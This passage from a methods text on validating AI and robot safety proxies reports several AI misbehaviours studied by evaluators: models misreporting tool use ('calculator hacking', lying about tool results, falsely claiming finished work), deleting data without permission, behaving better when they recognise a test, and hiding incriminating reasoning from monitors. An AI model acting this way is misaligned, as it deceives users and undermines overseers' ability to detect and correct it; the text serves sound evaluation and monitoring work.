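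Some methods find rare failures more efficiently than a fixed list of questions. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use signals from inside a language model to estimate which partial answers are more likely to end in a rare failure. They sample more continuations of those answers, then use weights to recover the original probability of failure. In tests on safety-related tasks, this gave more reliable estimates than ordinary sampling for the same effort.

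*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers often enough to study. The method then uses those answers to estimate how often the original model would produce them. The paper finds that many harmful outputs are too rare to show up in ordinary tests but would occur at the scale of real deployment. The method requires access to the model's weights (its learned parameters). It also relies on a language model to judge which answers are harmful, so that model's mistakes affect the estimate.

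### When cases are not independent

Test prompts written from the same template are clustered, like answers from one conversation, so the design effect applies to them too.

Suppose a chatbot passes 2,100 prompts made from 84 templates with 25 versions each, and the correlation within a template is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the prompts carry about as much information as 2,100/3.4 ≈ 618 independent ones. This raises the upper bound on the violation rate from 0.14% to about 0.48%.

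This correction is rough because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no violations. Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly, for example with a *beta-binomial* model, in which the violation rate varies from template to template. In this example, that model gives a bound of about 0.29%. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.1% would pass all 2,100 prompts about 35% of the time, compared with 12% if the prompts were independent.

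A team can't measure how strongly violations cluster from a test that had none, so it has to estimate the correlation from an earlier system that did fail, or assume a cautious value.

Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Claude 2 answered 328 prompts five times each, and on four prompts it gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual answers, so the rate per answer also matters, but the card doesn't include the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five such answers, so the observed rate per answer could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

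### Showing that the test can find a violation

A broken contact sensor would report no collisions, so before relying on 300 clean runs, the robot team should drive the robot into boxes on purpose and check that the sensor registers each contact. If it detects only 80% of them, the upper bound on the true contact rate rises from 0.99% to 0.99%/0.8, or about 1.24%.

Laboratory scientists call such a check a *positive control*. For a chatbot test, the control is a model the developer knows is capable of the harmful behaviour. The team also needs a *negative control*, a system known to be safe, because a test that flags every system can't be used to distinguish between the two.

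Kaur puts both controls into the likelihood ratio. If a testing procedure finds a violation with probability q₁ in an unsafe system and q₀ in an acceptable one, then n independent attempts that find nothing give

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a single clean attempt gives a ratio of 0.11. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to match that if the two possible violation rates were 0.1% and 0.05%. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, one clean attempt gives only 0.67, even though the procedure is just as good at breaking unsafe systems. Attack success rates, which report only q₁, leave out this difference. (These probabilities are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real procedures.)

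The controls need enough runs too. Suppose the procedure finds a violation in all 20 attempts on an unsafe system and in none of 20 on a safe one. The 95% lower bound on q₁ is then 0.861, and the 95% upper bound on q₀ is 0.139. The ratio for one clean attempt on the new system could therefore be as high as 0.139/0.861 ≈ 0.16.

An attempt here means a whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, has made one attempt. Counting each prompt as a separate attempt would greatly exaggerate the evidence. For a second attempt to be independent, a different expert has to start again without knowing what the first one learned.

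A control is useful only if it resembles the system under test. A model trained to answer every harmful request openly is easy to catch, so catching it is little evidence that the test would catch a model that fails only in unusual situations. A model might also behave better when it detects a test. In that case, q₁ measured on the control would be too high for that model, and a clean result would be weaker evidence than the formula implies. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them.

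### Using proxy scores to stretch scarce labels

Suppose experts can label only 1,000 answers, but a harm detector can score 100,000 more almost for free. Reporting the detector's flag rate as the violation rate would carry over its mistakes. The team can instead use the scores to correct for bad luck in the labelled sample:

estimate = violation rate in labelled cases + λ × (average score in unlabelled cases − average score in labelled cases)

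Take the detector from the earlier example, which catches 90% of violations and flags 5% of safe answers, and suppose 1% of answers violate the constraint. In the labelled sample, experts find 14 violations (1.4%) and the detector flags 70 answers (7.0%). Among the unlabelled answers it flags only 5.85%. The labelled sample seems to contain too many suspicious answers, so its violation rate is probably too high as well. For this detector the best λ is about 0.15, and the estimate becomes

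1.4% + 0.15 × (5.85% − 7.0%) ≈ 1.23%

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of this kind that gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the machine-learning model that supplies the scores. For an average, the original method amounts to setting λ to 1. This works well when the predictions are accurate, but with this detector it would make the variance nearly five times as large as it would be using the labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) instead estimates the best λ from the data. If the scores are useless, λ goes to about zero and the method relies on the labels.

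The estimate stays unbiased because the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. Both groups therefore have the same expected average score, so the correction is zero on average, however poor the scores are. This condition would fail if the labelled answers came from last year's chatbot and the unlabelled ones from this year's, or if experts labelled only the answers they found interesting.

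The team must also avoid fitting the detector to the labels it uses for the correction. It can set some labels aside for training, but that leaves fewer for the estimate. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the labels into parts, train on all but one, and use the remaining part for the correction, rotating until every label has been used for both. They found this consistently more powerful than setting labels aside. Estimating λ from the same labels also adds a very small bias.

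### How many labels the proxy is worth

With n labelled cases, N cases that have only a proxy score, and the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

(variance from the labels alone) × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)]

where ρ is the correlation between score and label. With unlimited proxy scores, the factor in brackets is 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.9 it is 0.19, so each label is worth about five. At ρ = 0.36, the correlation of the detector above, it is 0.87, which is like having 15% more labels. If only 0.1% of answers were violations, the same detector's correlation would fall to 0.12 and the gain to about 1.5%. For rare violations, a team will usually gain more by labelling high-risk cases more often and weighting them back, as Pinterest does.

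*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to vehicles and robots, with a simulator as the proxy. One experiment used 138 real drives through intersections, a simulated version of each, and 781 other simulated drives. The simulated and real distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation above 0.9. Adding the simulations cut the variance of the estimated average distance by 82.9%, making the estimate as precise as one from about 807 real drives alone. Even a perfect simulator could not have raised that number above 919, the total number of drives.

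The simulator helped much less with a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how closely the robot followed speed commands in 200 real runs, and added 400 simulated ones. The correlation was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the real runs to train a model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. The correlation rose to 0.62, but the variance was still only about 6% lower than with the real runs alone. Luo and colleagues say the same improvement would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the 50 training runs. With those included, the gain is equivalent to only about 6% more tests.

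These methods estimate an average, which may hide dangerous conditions. They also fail when the labelled sample contains no violations, because the estimated λ and the calculated variance are then both zero, and the interval has zero width. In that case, the team has to go back to the exact bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which depends only on the labels.

### Checking the result as data arrive

Collecting labels is expensive, so a team may want to stop as soon as the evidence is good enough. Ordinary confidence bounds aren't valid when used this way. Suppose the robot team plans to stop once the 95% upper bound on the contact rate falls below 2%. This can happen after 149 runs with no contacts, 236 with one, or 313 with two. A robot with a true rate of 2% has at most a 5% chance of meeting the standard at each point considered alone, but about a 9% chance of meeting it at one or more of the three.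 More checks would raise the chance further.

An *anytime-valid* test keeps the error below 5% however often the team looks. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the contact rate is below 2%. After each run, the money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (0.02 − Y)

where Y is 1 if the run ended in contact and 0 if it didn't, and λ is now the size of the bet. If the true rate is 2% or higher, the gambler can't expect to make a profit. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, says that the chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1/20. The team can check after every run and accept the robot when the gambler reaches 20.

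With λ = 0.5, each run without contact multiplies the money by 1.01 and each contact multiplies it by 0.51. The robot passes after 302 runs without contact, and each contact adds about 68 runs. With a larger bet, the robot can pass after fewer runs without contact, but each contact adds more runs. At λ = 1, it passes after 152 runs without contact, but one contact adds almost 200.

### A promotion test for robots trained in simulation

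*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses this kind of test to decide whether a policy trained in simulation can replace one already working in the real environment. The simulated cost is a proxy for the real one. The paper's method, Dejavu, uses the simulator only to produce candidate policies, and uses real data to approve them.

The candidate doesn't run in the real environment during the test. The current policy does, and the method gives more weight to runs in which the candidate would have been more likely to take the same actions. For each step, it calculates

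weight = product, over all actions so far, of (probability under the candidate / probability under the current policy)

If the candidate would have chosen each of three actions 1.2 times as often, the weight after three steps is 1.2³ ≈ 1.73. Multiplying each step's real cost by its weight and averaging over many runs estimates the candidate's expected cost. An anytime-valid test then gives an upper bound on that expected cost. Dejavu promotes the candidate if this bound, plus an allowance for costs after the recorded run ends, is within the limit.

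The test bounds the candidate's expected total cost, with later costs counting for less, but not the cost of the worst run. Dejavu divides a total error allowance among an unlimited series of promotions, giving half to tests against the starting policy, a sixth to tests against the next one, then a twelfth, and so on. A successful test passes its share on. In the experiments, the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy was supposed to stay below 10%, including a 2.5% chance that the starting policy was unsafe.

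The guarantee doesn't require an accurate simulator, but it has other conditions:

- Each step's cost has a known maximum.
- The weights never exceed a known cap.
- Nobody trains or chooses the candidate using real data from the current policy.
- The starting policy is safe, or has passed a test of its own.
- Runs are independent, and real conditions don't change.

The cap on the weights also limits how much the candidate can differ from the current policy. The cap was about 2.7 in the experiments, so a candidate that met this condition could have at most about 2.7 times the current policy's expected cost over the recorded run.

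The condition did not hold exactly, so the proof doesn't fully cover these experiments. When a weight exceeds the cap, Dejavu cuts it down, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. The average share of weight left after cutting was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 in the three tasks, instead of 1. If the share was 0.80 at every step, the estimate could miss a cost of about 20 in the worst case, and the limit in that task was 5. Actual errors were probably much smaller, because this calculation assumes the highest possible cost wherever Dejavu cut a weight.

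Tangri and Calliess found that Dejavu stayed within its error allowance in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. The "real" environments were also simulations, with different physical settings. Each task had only 20 training runs. Even if none led to an unsafe deployment, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe deployments would be 14%, above the 10% allowance. The method also needs a lot of data, using an average of 8.7 and 9.6 million steps in the "real" environment in the two larger tasks. The test needs more data when a candidate's cost is closer to the limit. When random variation in the weighted costs is the main difficulty, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

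## Forecasting behaviour in deployment and checking the forecast

The tests so far use cases that the team already has or can produce. A forecast of behaviour after release is a stricter test, because the cases used to check it don't exist yet, so nobody can have fitted the proxy to them. The team writes down the violation rate it expects and fixes the procedure for measuring it, then releases the system and compares the measured rate with the forecast.

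Freezing the measuring procedure matters as much as freezing the forecast. Suppose a team forecasts 20 violations per 100,000 answers using a grader that misses half of all violations, then switches to a perfect grader after release and finds 40. The forecast looks wrong by a factor of two, even though the original grader would have found the predicted 20. OpenAI had a similar problem after publishing forecasts for GPT-5.5. By the time it tested the next model, GPT-5.6, it had changed its method so much that it considered a fair check of those forecasts infeasible. A team can avoid this by keeping the old procedure working and running it alongside the new one.

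A forecast also has to beat a *naive baseline*, a prediction that requires no testing of the new system. The usual baseline is the old version's violation rate. Successive versions are often similar, so this can be hard to beat. If the old chatbot had 62 violations per 100,000 answers and the new one has 63, a forecast of 60 is little evidence that the proxy works, because the baseline of 62 was closer.

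### Simulating a deployment

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they tried this at OpenAI. Their method has five steps:

1. Sample conversations at random from the current model's recent traffic. Cut each one off after a user's message and keep everything up to that point, which they call the *prefix*.
2. Let the candidate model write the next answer.
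3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Write a grading prompt for each category of misbehaviour and freeze it. The share of simulated answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the ChatGPT deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories it covered, 11 were forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and 9 were mainly misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the results may not hold for them.

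The audit in step 3 has had one success, and it was retrospective. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught *calculator hacking* in GPT-5.1 before release. In this behaviour, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur more than about 3 times in 100,000 answers. This threshold assumes that the audit finds any behaviour that appears at least 10 times in 700,000 answers. A behaviour expected to appear 20 times (20/700,000 ≈ 0.003%) has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. If there are at most 10 such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic, but the assumption that it finds everything that appears at least 10 times is supported by one fairly common example.

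### What "outcome-blinded" meant

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 in early March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, weeks after release. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until 21 April. The team calls the new forecasts *outcome-blinded* because it registered them after the outcomes had occurred but before seeing them.

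This rules out fitting the forecasts directly to the results, but it is weaker than a true forecast because a team can learn about a released model in other ways, such as from users' complaints.

After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two errors in their registered figures. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the naive baseline look worse than it was. The other error had weakened the comparison with OpenAI's usual test prompts. Both corrections were unfavourable to their own method, and they acknowledge that the corrected comparisons are no longer blind.

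### Predicting the direction of change

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across the nine content categories that both methods cover. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

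The gap is less certain than it looks. Three of the six errors from the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. With extremism included, the two methods differed in only five cases, and the simulation was right in all five (p ≈ 0.06, two-sided sign test).

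A team also cannot know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparisons, large and small, forecasts from the simulation were correct in 20 and forecasts from the challenging prompts were correct in 16.

The forecasts OpenAI published at release did worse. They appeared in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026); a *system card* is a developer's report on the tests of a new model. The simulated rates were lower than GPT-5.2's in 8 of 11 content categories, but the later study found that 8 of the 11 rates rose in production. The forecast direction was right in only 4 categories. The comparison is rough because the card and the study used different versions of the pipeline. Still, the card described a very significant increase in disallowed content as unlikely, but the measured rate of hateful content more than doubled, from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000.

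### Predicting the rates

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories in each of three releases), the forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, the only release whose forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). The table shows some of its best and worst results, in cases per 100,000 answers.

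| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But it forecast that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, when in fact the hacking tripled, a 21-fold error. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

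A forecast can fail in these ways and still correlate highly with the observed rates, because the correlation pools different kinds of misbehaviour, some of which are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000, so any forecast that puts fabricated facts high and extremism low will correlate with them. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the log-scale correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is roughly 1.5-fold for both.

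Correlating the *changes* removes the stable differences between categories. On the log scale, the forecast and real changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 correlate at about 0.39, or 0.73 if calculator hacking is excluded. The simulation seems to contain information about what will change, but a bad error in one category can hide it.

The scoring rule also affects the verdict. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the real rate q with

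loss = −[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

This loss is lowest on average when p equals the true rate, but it gives most weight to common categories. Forecasting 127 fabricated facts when there were 322 adds more than 25 times as much loss as forecasting 0.9 cases of extremism when there were 4.6, even though the first forecast was too low by a factor of about 2.5 and the second by a factor of about 5. A team that cares more about rare, severe harms should choose weights for the categories before release.

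With 20 categories, p = 0.66 doesn't prove that the simulation and the baseline are equally good. For a release decision, it makes sense to report both and investigate wherever they disagree strongly.

### Separating the sources of error

A simulated rate can be wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. After release, the team can separate these errors by also simulating the new model on prefixes from its own traffic:

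forecast / real rate = (forecast / simulated rate on new prefixes) × (simulated rate on new prefixes / real rate)

The first ratio measures the effect of the prefixes and the second the effect of the environment. If the forecast is 30, the simulated rate on new prefixes 20 and the real rate 40, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is only a quarter below the real rate.

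In the GPT-5.4 study, the largest errors came mostly from simulating the environment imperfectly. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this difference.

Tools are a harder problem because an agent may read files, send network requests and delete data, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used another language model to generate the tools' responses. This simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge model then had to pick the real run from pairs of one real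 and one simulated run. It picked the simulated run in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these resources and in 49.5% when it had all of them, where chance would give 50%. However, the team had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge, and a different one might still distinguish the runs.

A team can check the environment before release by simulating the *current* model, whose real rates it already knows, on that model's own traffic. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.5-fold. Some of that error is chance. If the grader finds K₁ cases in one sample and K₂ in another of the same size, the standard error of the log ratio is about √(1/K₁ + 1/K₂). With five cases in each sample, 90% of comparisons would show an error of no more than roughly 2.8-fold from chance alone. With 100 in each, that limit falls to about 1.3-fold. OpenAI found that several of its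 errors were larger than chance would explain.

Comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old model cancels any environment error that affects both equally. OpenAI used this approach on its employees' coding traffic and forecast that GPT-5.6 would take severe unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. This supports the method, although some of the prefixes came from employees already using a preliminary version of GPT-5.6.

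Neither ratio accounts for the grader's mistakes. GPT-5, a model from the same developer, graded both the simulated and the real answers. The study therefore tests whether simulated traffic predicts GPT-5's grades on real traffic, but not whether those grades are correct.

To detect misaligned behaviour, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, which may become less revealing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than the previous model in simulated coding traffic. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour being harder to detect.

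### Public conversations as a stand-in

Outside researchers cannot see a company's traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, could replace that traffic. They had five OpenAI models write new final answers to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, graded the answers in 19 categories, and compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

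The log-scale correlation was 0.65. The typical error was about threefold, and 95% of the forecasts had errors of less than about 11-fold. The correlation pools categories that differ greatly in how common they are. Within a single category, the rank correlation between the models' WildChat and real rates averaged 0.57, so the method detects some differences between models. But in the main study, using WildChat to predict which of two models had the lower rate gave the right answer only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

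The method's errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected with agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work, than in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools (about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had one or two user messages), so it rarely includes the situations in which these failures occur. An outside auditor could use WildChat for a rough estimate of ordinary chatbot failures, but not to approve an agent.

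Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. Repeating the comparison with a second judge barely changed the ranking, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

### When the model can tell it is being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise a test. It threatens every measurement in this field, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Suppose a chatbot violates the constraint in 0.1% of answers when it takes the conversation to be real and in 0.01% when it takes it to be a test. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, the measured rate is

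0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 0.1% ≈ 0.011%

If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in deployment is about 0.096%, nearly nine times as high.

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. Other graders searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how someone might monitor or grade it.

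| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | States that it is a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

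The simulation is much closer to real traffic than any of the ordinary tests. The detector seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions, and these rarely appear in prefixes from real conversations.

However, a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The detector identified nearly all the AIME problems, but the model rarely reasoned about grading while solving them. The second and third measures also miss any awareness that the model doesn't write down. And GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model has to continue an older model's and might notice that the earlier answers aren't its own. A team could test this by repeating the comparison with the candidate model, using prefixes from the older one.

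### Checks after release

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's real rates from one to three weeks after release. A forecast that holds for that long can still fail later, after users find new ways to use the system or the developer changes its instructions.

The most useful check is a regular supply of fresh outcome labels, including labels for cases the proxy did not flag. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a week and a classifier flags 10,000 of them. Experts label 200 flagged answers and find 60 harmful, then label 2,000 unflagged ones and find 2. The estimated number of harmful answers is

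10,000 × 60/200 + 990,000 × 2/2,000 = 3,000 + 990 = 3,990

so the classifier catches about 75% of them. Three months later, the classifier still flags 10,000 answers and 30% of these are still harmful, but the experts now find 12 harmful answers among 2,000 unflagged ones. The estimate has risen to 8,940, and the classifier catches only 34%. A team that labelled only flagged answers would have noticed nothing. (A change from 2 to 12 is unlikely to be chance, with p ≈ 0.01, but a change from 2 to 5 could easily be.)

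Between rounds of labelling, cheaper signals can show that conditions have drifted away from those of the validation:

- The proxy's flag rate or the spread of its scores changes.
- Inputs change, for example because users write in new languages or connect new tools.
- The automated grader and the experts disagree more often.
- Users report more harm while the flag rate stays the same.

None of these proves that the proxy has failed, and some variation is normal. In the ChatGPT data, misbehaviour rates typically changed more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Alarms based only on sampling error would therefore go off too often. If a team expects 20 violations a week, sampling error alone gives a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a week with 32 looks alarming. If the standard deviation of past weekly counts is 8, the same week is only 1.5 standard deviations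 above normal.

The team should decide before release what it will do if the forecast fails, because withdrawing a popular product is harder once people depend on it. The plan should name a limit, an action and a person with the authority to act. For example, a developer might forecast 20 violations per 100,000 answers and agree to restore the old version if the rate is clearly above 40. If graders then find 104 violations in 200,000 answers, the rate is 52 per 100,000. Its one-sided 95% lower bound is about 44, which is above the limit, so the developer restores the old version. If the team checks every week, it needs an anytime-valid test to control the chance of a false alarm. For the most severe harms, one confirmed case may be a better limit than any rate.

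Some systems can do damage long before a weekly report arrives. For its internal use of Astra, OpenAI runs automated monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work in progress. A robot needs a fallback that works within a fraction of a second, such as braking when its bumper sensor registers contact. The team also has to test the fallback, because an older chatbot version kept in reserve may no longer work with the current tools, and a robot that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind.

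## A published validation study, recalculated

Wang presented a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026 that applies several of the tests described so far to a safety proxy, a robot's uncertainty about its own predictions. Engineers sometimes make a planner avoid routes where these predictions are uncertain, hoping that it will also avoid accidents. Wang compared the uncertainty with collisions in simulation, ran equivalence tests, and let a planner minimise the uncertainty.

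### The robot, the planner and the four signals

The simulated robot crosses a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed round obstacles and four moving ones, placed at random in each run. It has a 32-beam laser scanner (lidar) with a range of 5 metres and is given the goal's position. A run ends when the robot reaches the goal, collides, or has taken 200 steps. The robot receives +5 for reaching the goal and −5 for a collision, and loses a small amount at each step for effort and distance from the goal.

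The robot plans with a *world model*, a program trained to predict what will happen after each action. Wang trained four and tested each in 200 runs:

| World model | How it predicts | Prediction error | Collisions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM | Neural network with a memory and a random component | 0.72 | 12% | −1.97 |
| Ensemble | Average of three Residual models | 0.90 | 38% | −4.49 |
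| Residual | Simple physics plus a learned correction | 1.18 | 18% | −2.54 |
| Pure Learned | Neural network without the physics | 1.47 | 14% | −2.15 |

At each step, the planner draws 50 action sequences at random, each 10 steps long. It predicts the result of each one and carries out the first action of the cheapest:

cost = final distance from the goal + 0.01 × (sum of squared actions) + λ × risk

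Without the last term, nothing in the cost keeps the robot away from obstacles. Wang tried four signals as the risk:

- *Model uncertainty* is how much the ensemble's three networks disagree about the next state. For a single network, it is the spread of 20 predictions, each with random parts of the network switched off.
- *Minimum distance* is the shortest lidar reading along the predicted route. A shorter distance adds more to the cost.
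- *Time to collision* is the first predicted step on which the robot comes within 0.4 metres of an obstacle.
- A *learned collision predictor* estimates the chance that the next step ends in a collision, based on about 50,000 labelled steps.

With no risk term, the robot collided in 26% of 200 runs. Penalising model uncertainty raised this to 34%, while the other three signals lowered it to 14%, 11% and 1%. Wang gives an AUC for three of the signals: 0.60 for uncertainty, 0.97 for the learned predictor and 1.00 for minimum distance.

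Across about 50,000 states that the robot visited, uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle had a correlation of only 0.108. The correlation was 0.04 in open space, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang's explanation is that the models can predict a moving obstacle's path once the lidar has detected it, so their predictions agree close to it. Their predictions differ more in open areas, where they have less training data. A planner that avoids uncertainty may therefore choose narrow gaps over open space.

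### Did the uncertainty penalty cause collisions?

Wang's tables contain enough detail to check several of these claims. The intervals, p-values and power figures below are new calculations from the published numbers, except those credited to Wang.

The two collision rates correspond to 52 and 68 collisions in 200 runs each. If the two sets of runs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −1 to +17 percentage points (p ≈ 0.08), so the rise could be due to chance.

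Wang used the same obstacle layouts with and without the penalty, so a paired analysis might narrow the interval. Whether the interval would exclude zero depends on how many runs changed outcome. If the penalty turned 41 safe runs into collisions and 25 collisions into safe runs, for a total of 66 changes, the paired interval would just exclude zero. With more changes and the same net rise of 16 collisions, it would include zero. We would expect about 85 changes if the two sets of outcomes were unrelated. Wang reports a paired p-value below 0.0001, but it compares the uncertainty penalty with the learned predictor, not with no penalty.

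Wang also found that collisions kept rising as the weight λ increased, which supports the claim of harm. Even the unpaired interval rules out a reduction in collisions of more than about 1 point, so the penalty didn't make the robot noticeably safer, though it may not have made it more dangerous.

The other signals have much clearer benefits. Even the smallest, a drop from 26% to 14%, has an unpaired interval of 4 to 20 points.

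### Equivalent reward is not equivalent safety

Wang's other main claim is that planning worked equally well with all four world models, although their prediction errors differed by a factor of two. The supporting TOST results, which use a margin of 1 reward unit, cover only three of the models. The ensemble had the second-lowest prediction error but by far the most collisions, so the claim can't apply to it.

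An unpaired TOST based on the published averages and intervals gives different p-values for the remaining pairs:

| Pair | Difference in reward | p reported by Wang | p recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual and Pure Learned | 0.39 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| RSSM and Residual | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.11 |
| RSSM and Pure Learned | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

Only the last pair is clearly equivalent in the recalculation. Pairing could explain the first two gaps if the models tended to succeed and fail on the same layouts. The third gap would instead require a negative correlation, about −0.35, between the rewards of RSSM and Pure Learned. It's hard to see why one model would do well on the layouts where the other did badly.

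Wang states that 200 runs per model gave more than 95% power to detect an effect of 0.5 reward units. The published intervals suggest that the power was much lower. The chance of showing equivalence would be about 77% if two models were truly equal and 41% if they differed by 0.5.

The paper also calls the margin conservative because a smaller one "would only strengthen the equivalence finding". A smaller margin makes the claim stronger but the test harder to pass. With a margin of 0.5, none of the three pairs would pass the unpaired test, and the observed difference between RSSM and Residual would itself be too large.

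Using reward as the outcome is a bigger problem for a safety claim. Replacing a success with a collision lowers a run's reward by 10 units, so a margin of 1 unit would allow collisions to replace successes in 10% of runs. RSSM collided in 12% of runs and Residual in 18%. The 90% interval for that difference is about 0 to 12 points, so the two models can't be called equivalent in safety even with a margin of 10 points.

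Wang calls two models equivalent on a separate task, balancing a pendulum with hidden friction, because a test for a difference gave p = 0.42. A non-significant difference can't show that the models are equivalent, as with the harm rates of 2% and 4% earlier.

Two other details of the data need explaining. Wang says that the 200 training runs contain about 57,000 steps, but 200 runs of at most 200 steps each can contain no more than 40,000. The test results also vary surprisingly little between batches. Each model had 200 test runs in four batches of 50, and RSSM's batches had 7, 5, 6 and 6 collisions. The other three models' batches were just as similar. If all the runs were independent, such close agreement in all four models would occur about 3 times in 100,000. If the batches shared layouts or were linked in some other way, the intervals here are too narrow.

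### What the weak correlation shows

The overall correlation of 0.108 and the AUC of 0.60 both mean that uncertainty tends to be slightly higher where the danger is greater, although Wang describes uncertainty as "anti-correlated with safety". If the penalty did cause collisions, it did so despite this weak correlation in the right direction, which would make this a case of the surrogate paradox.

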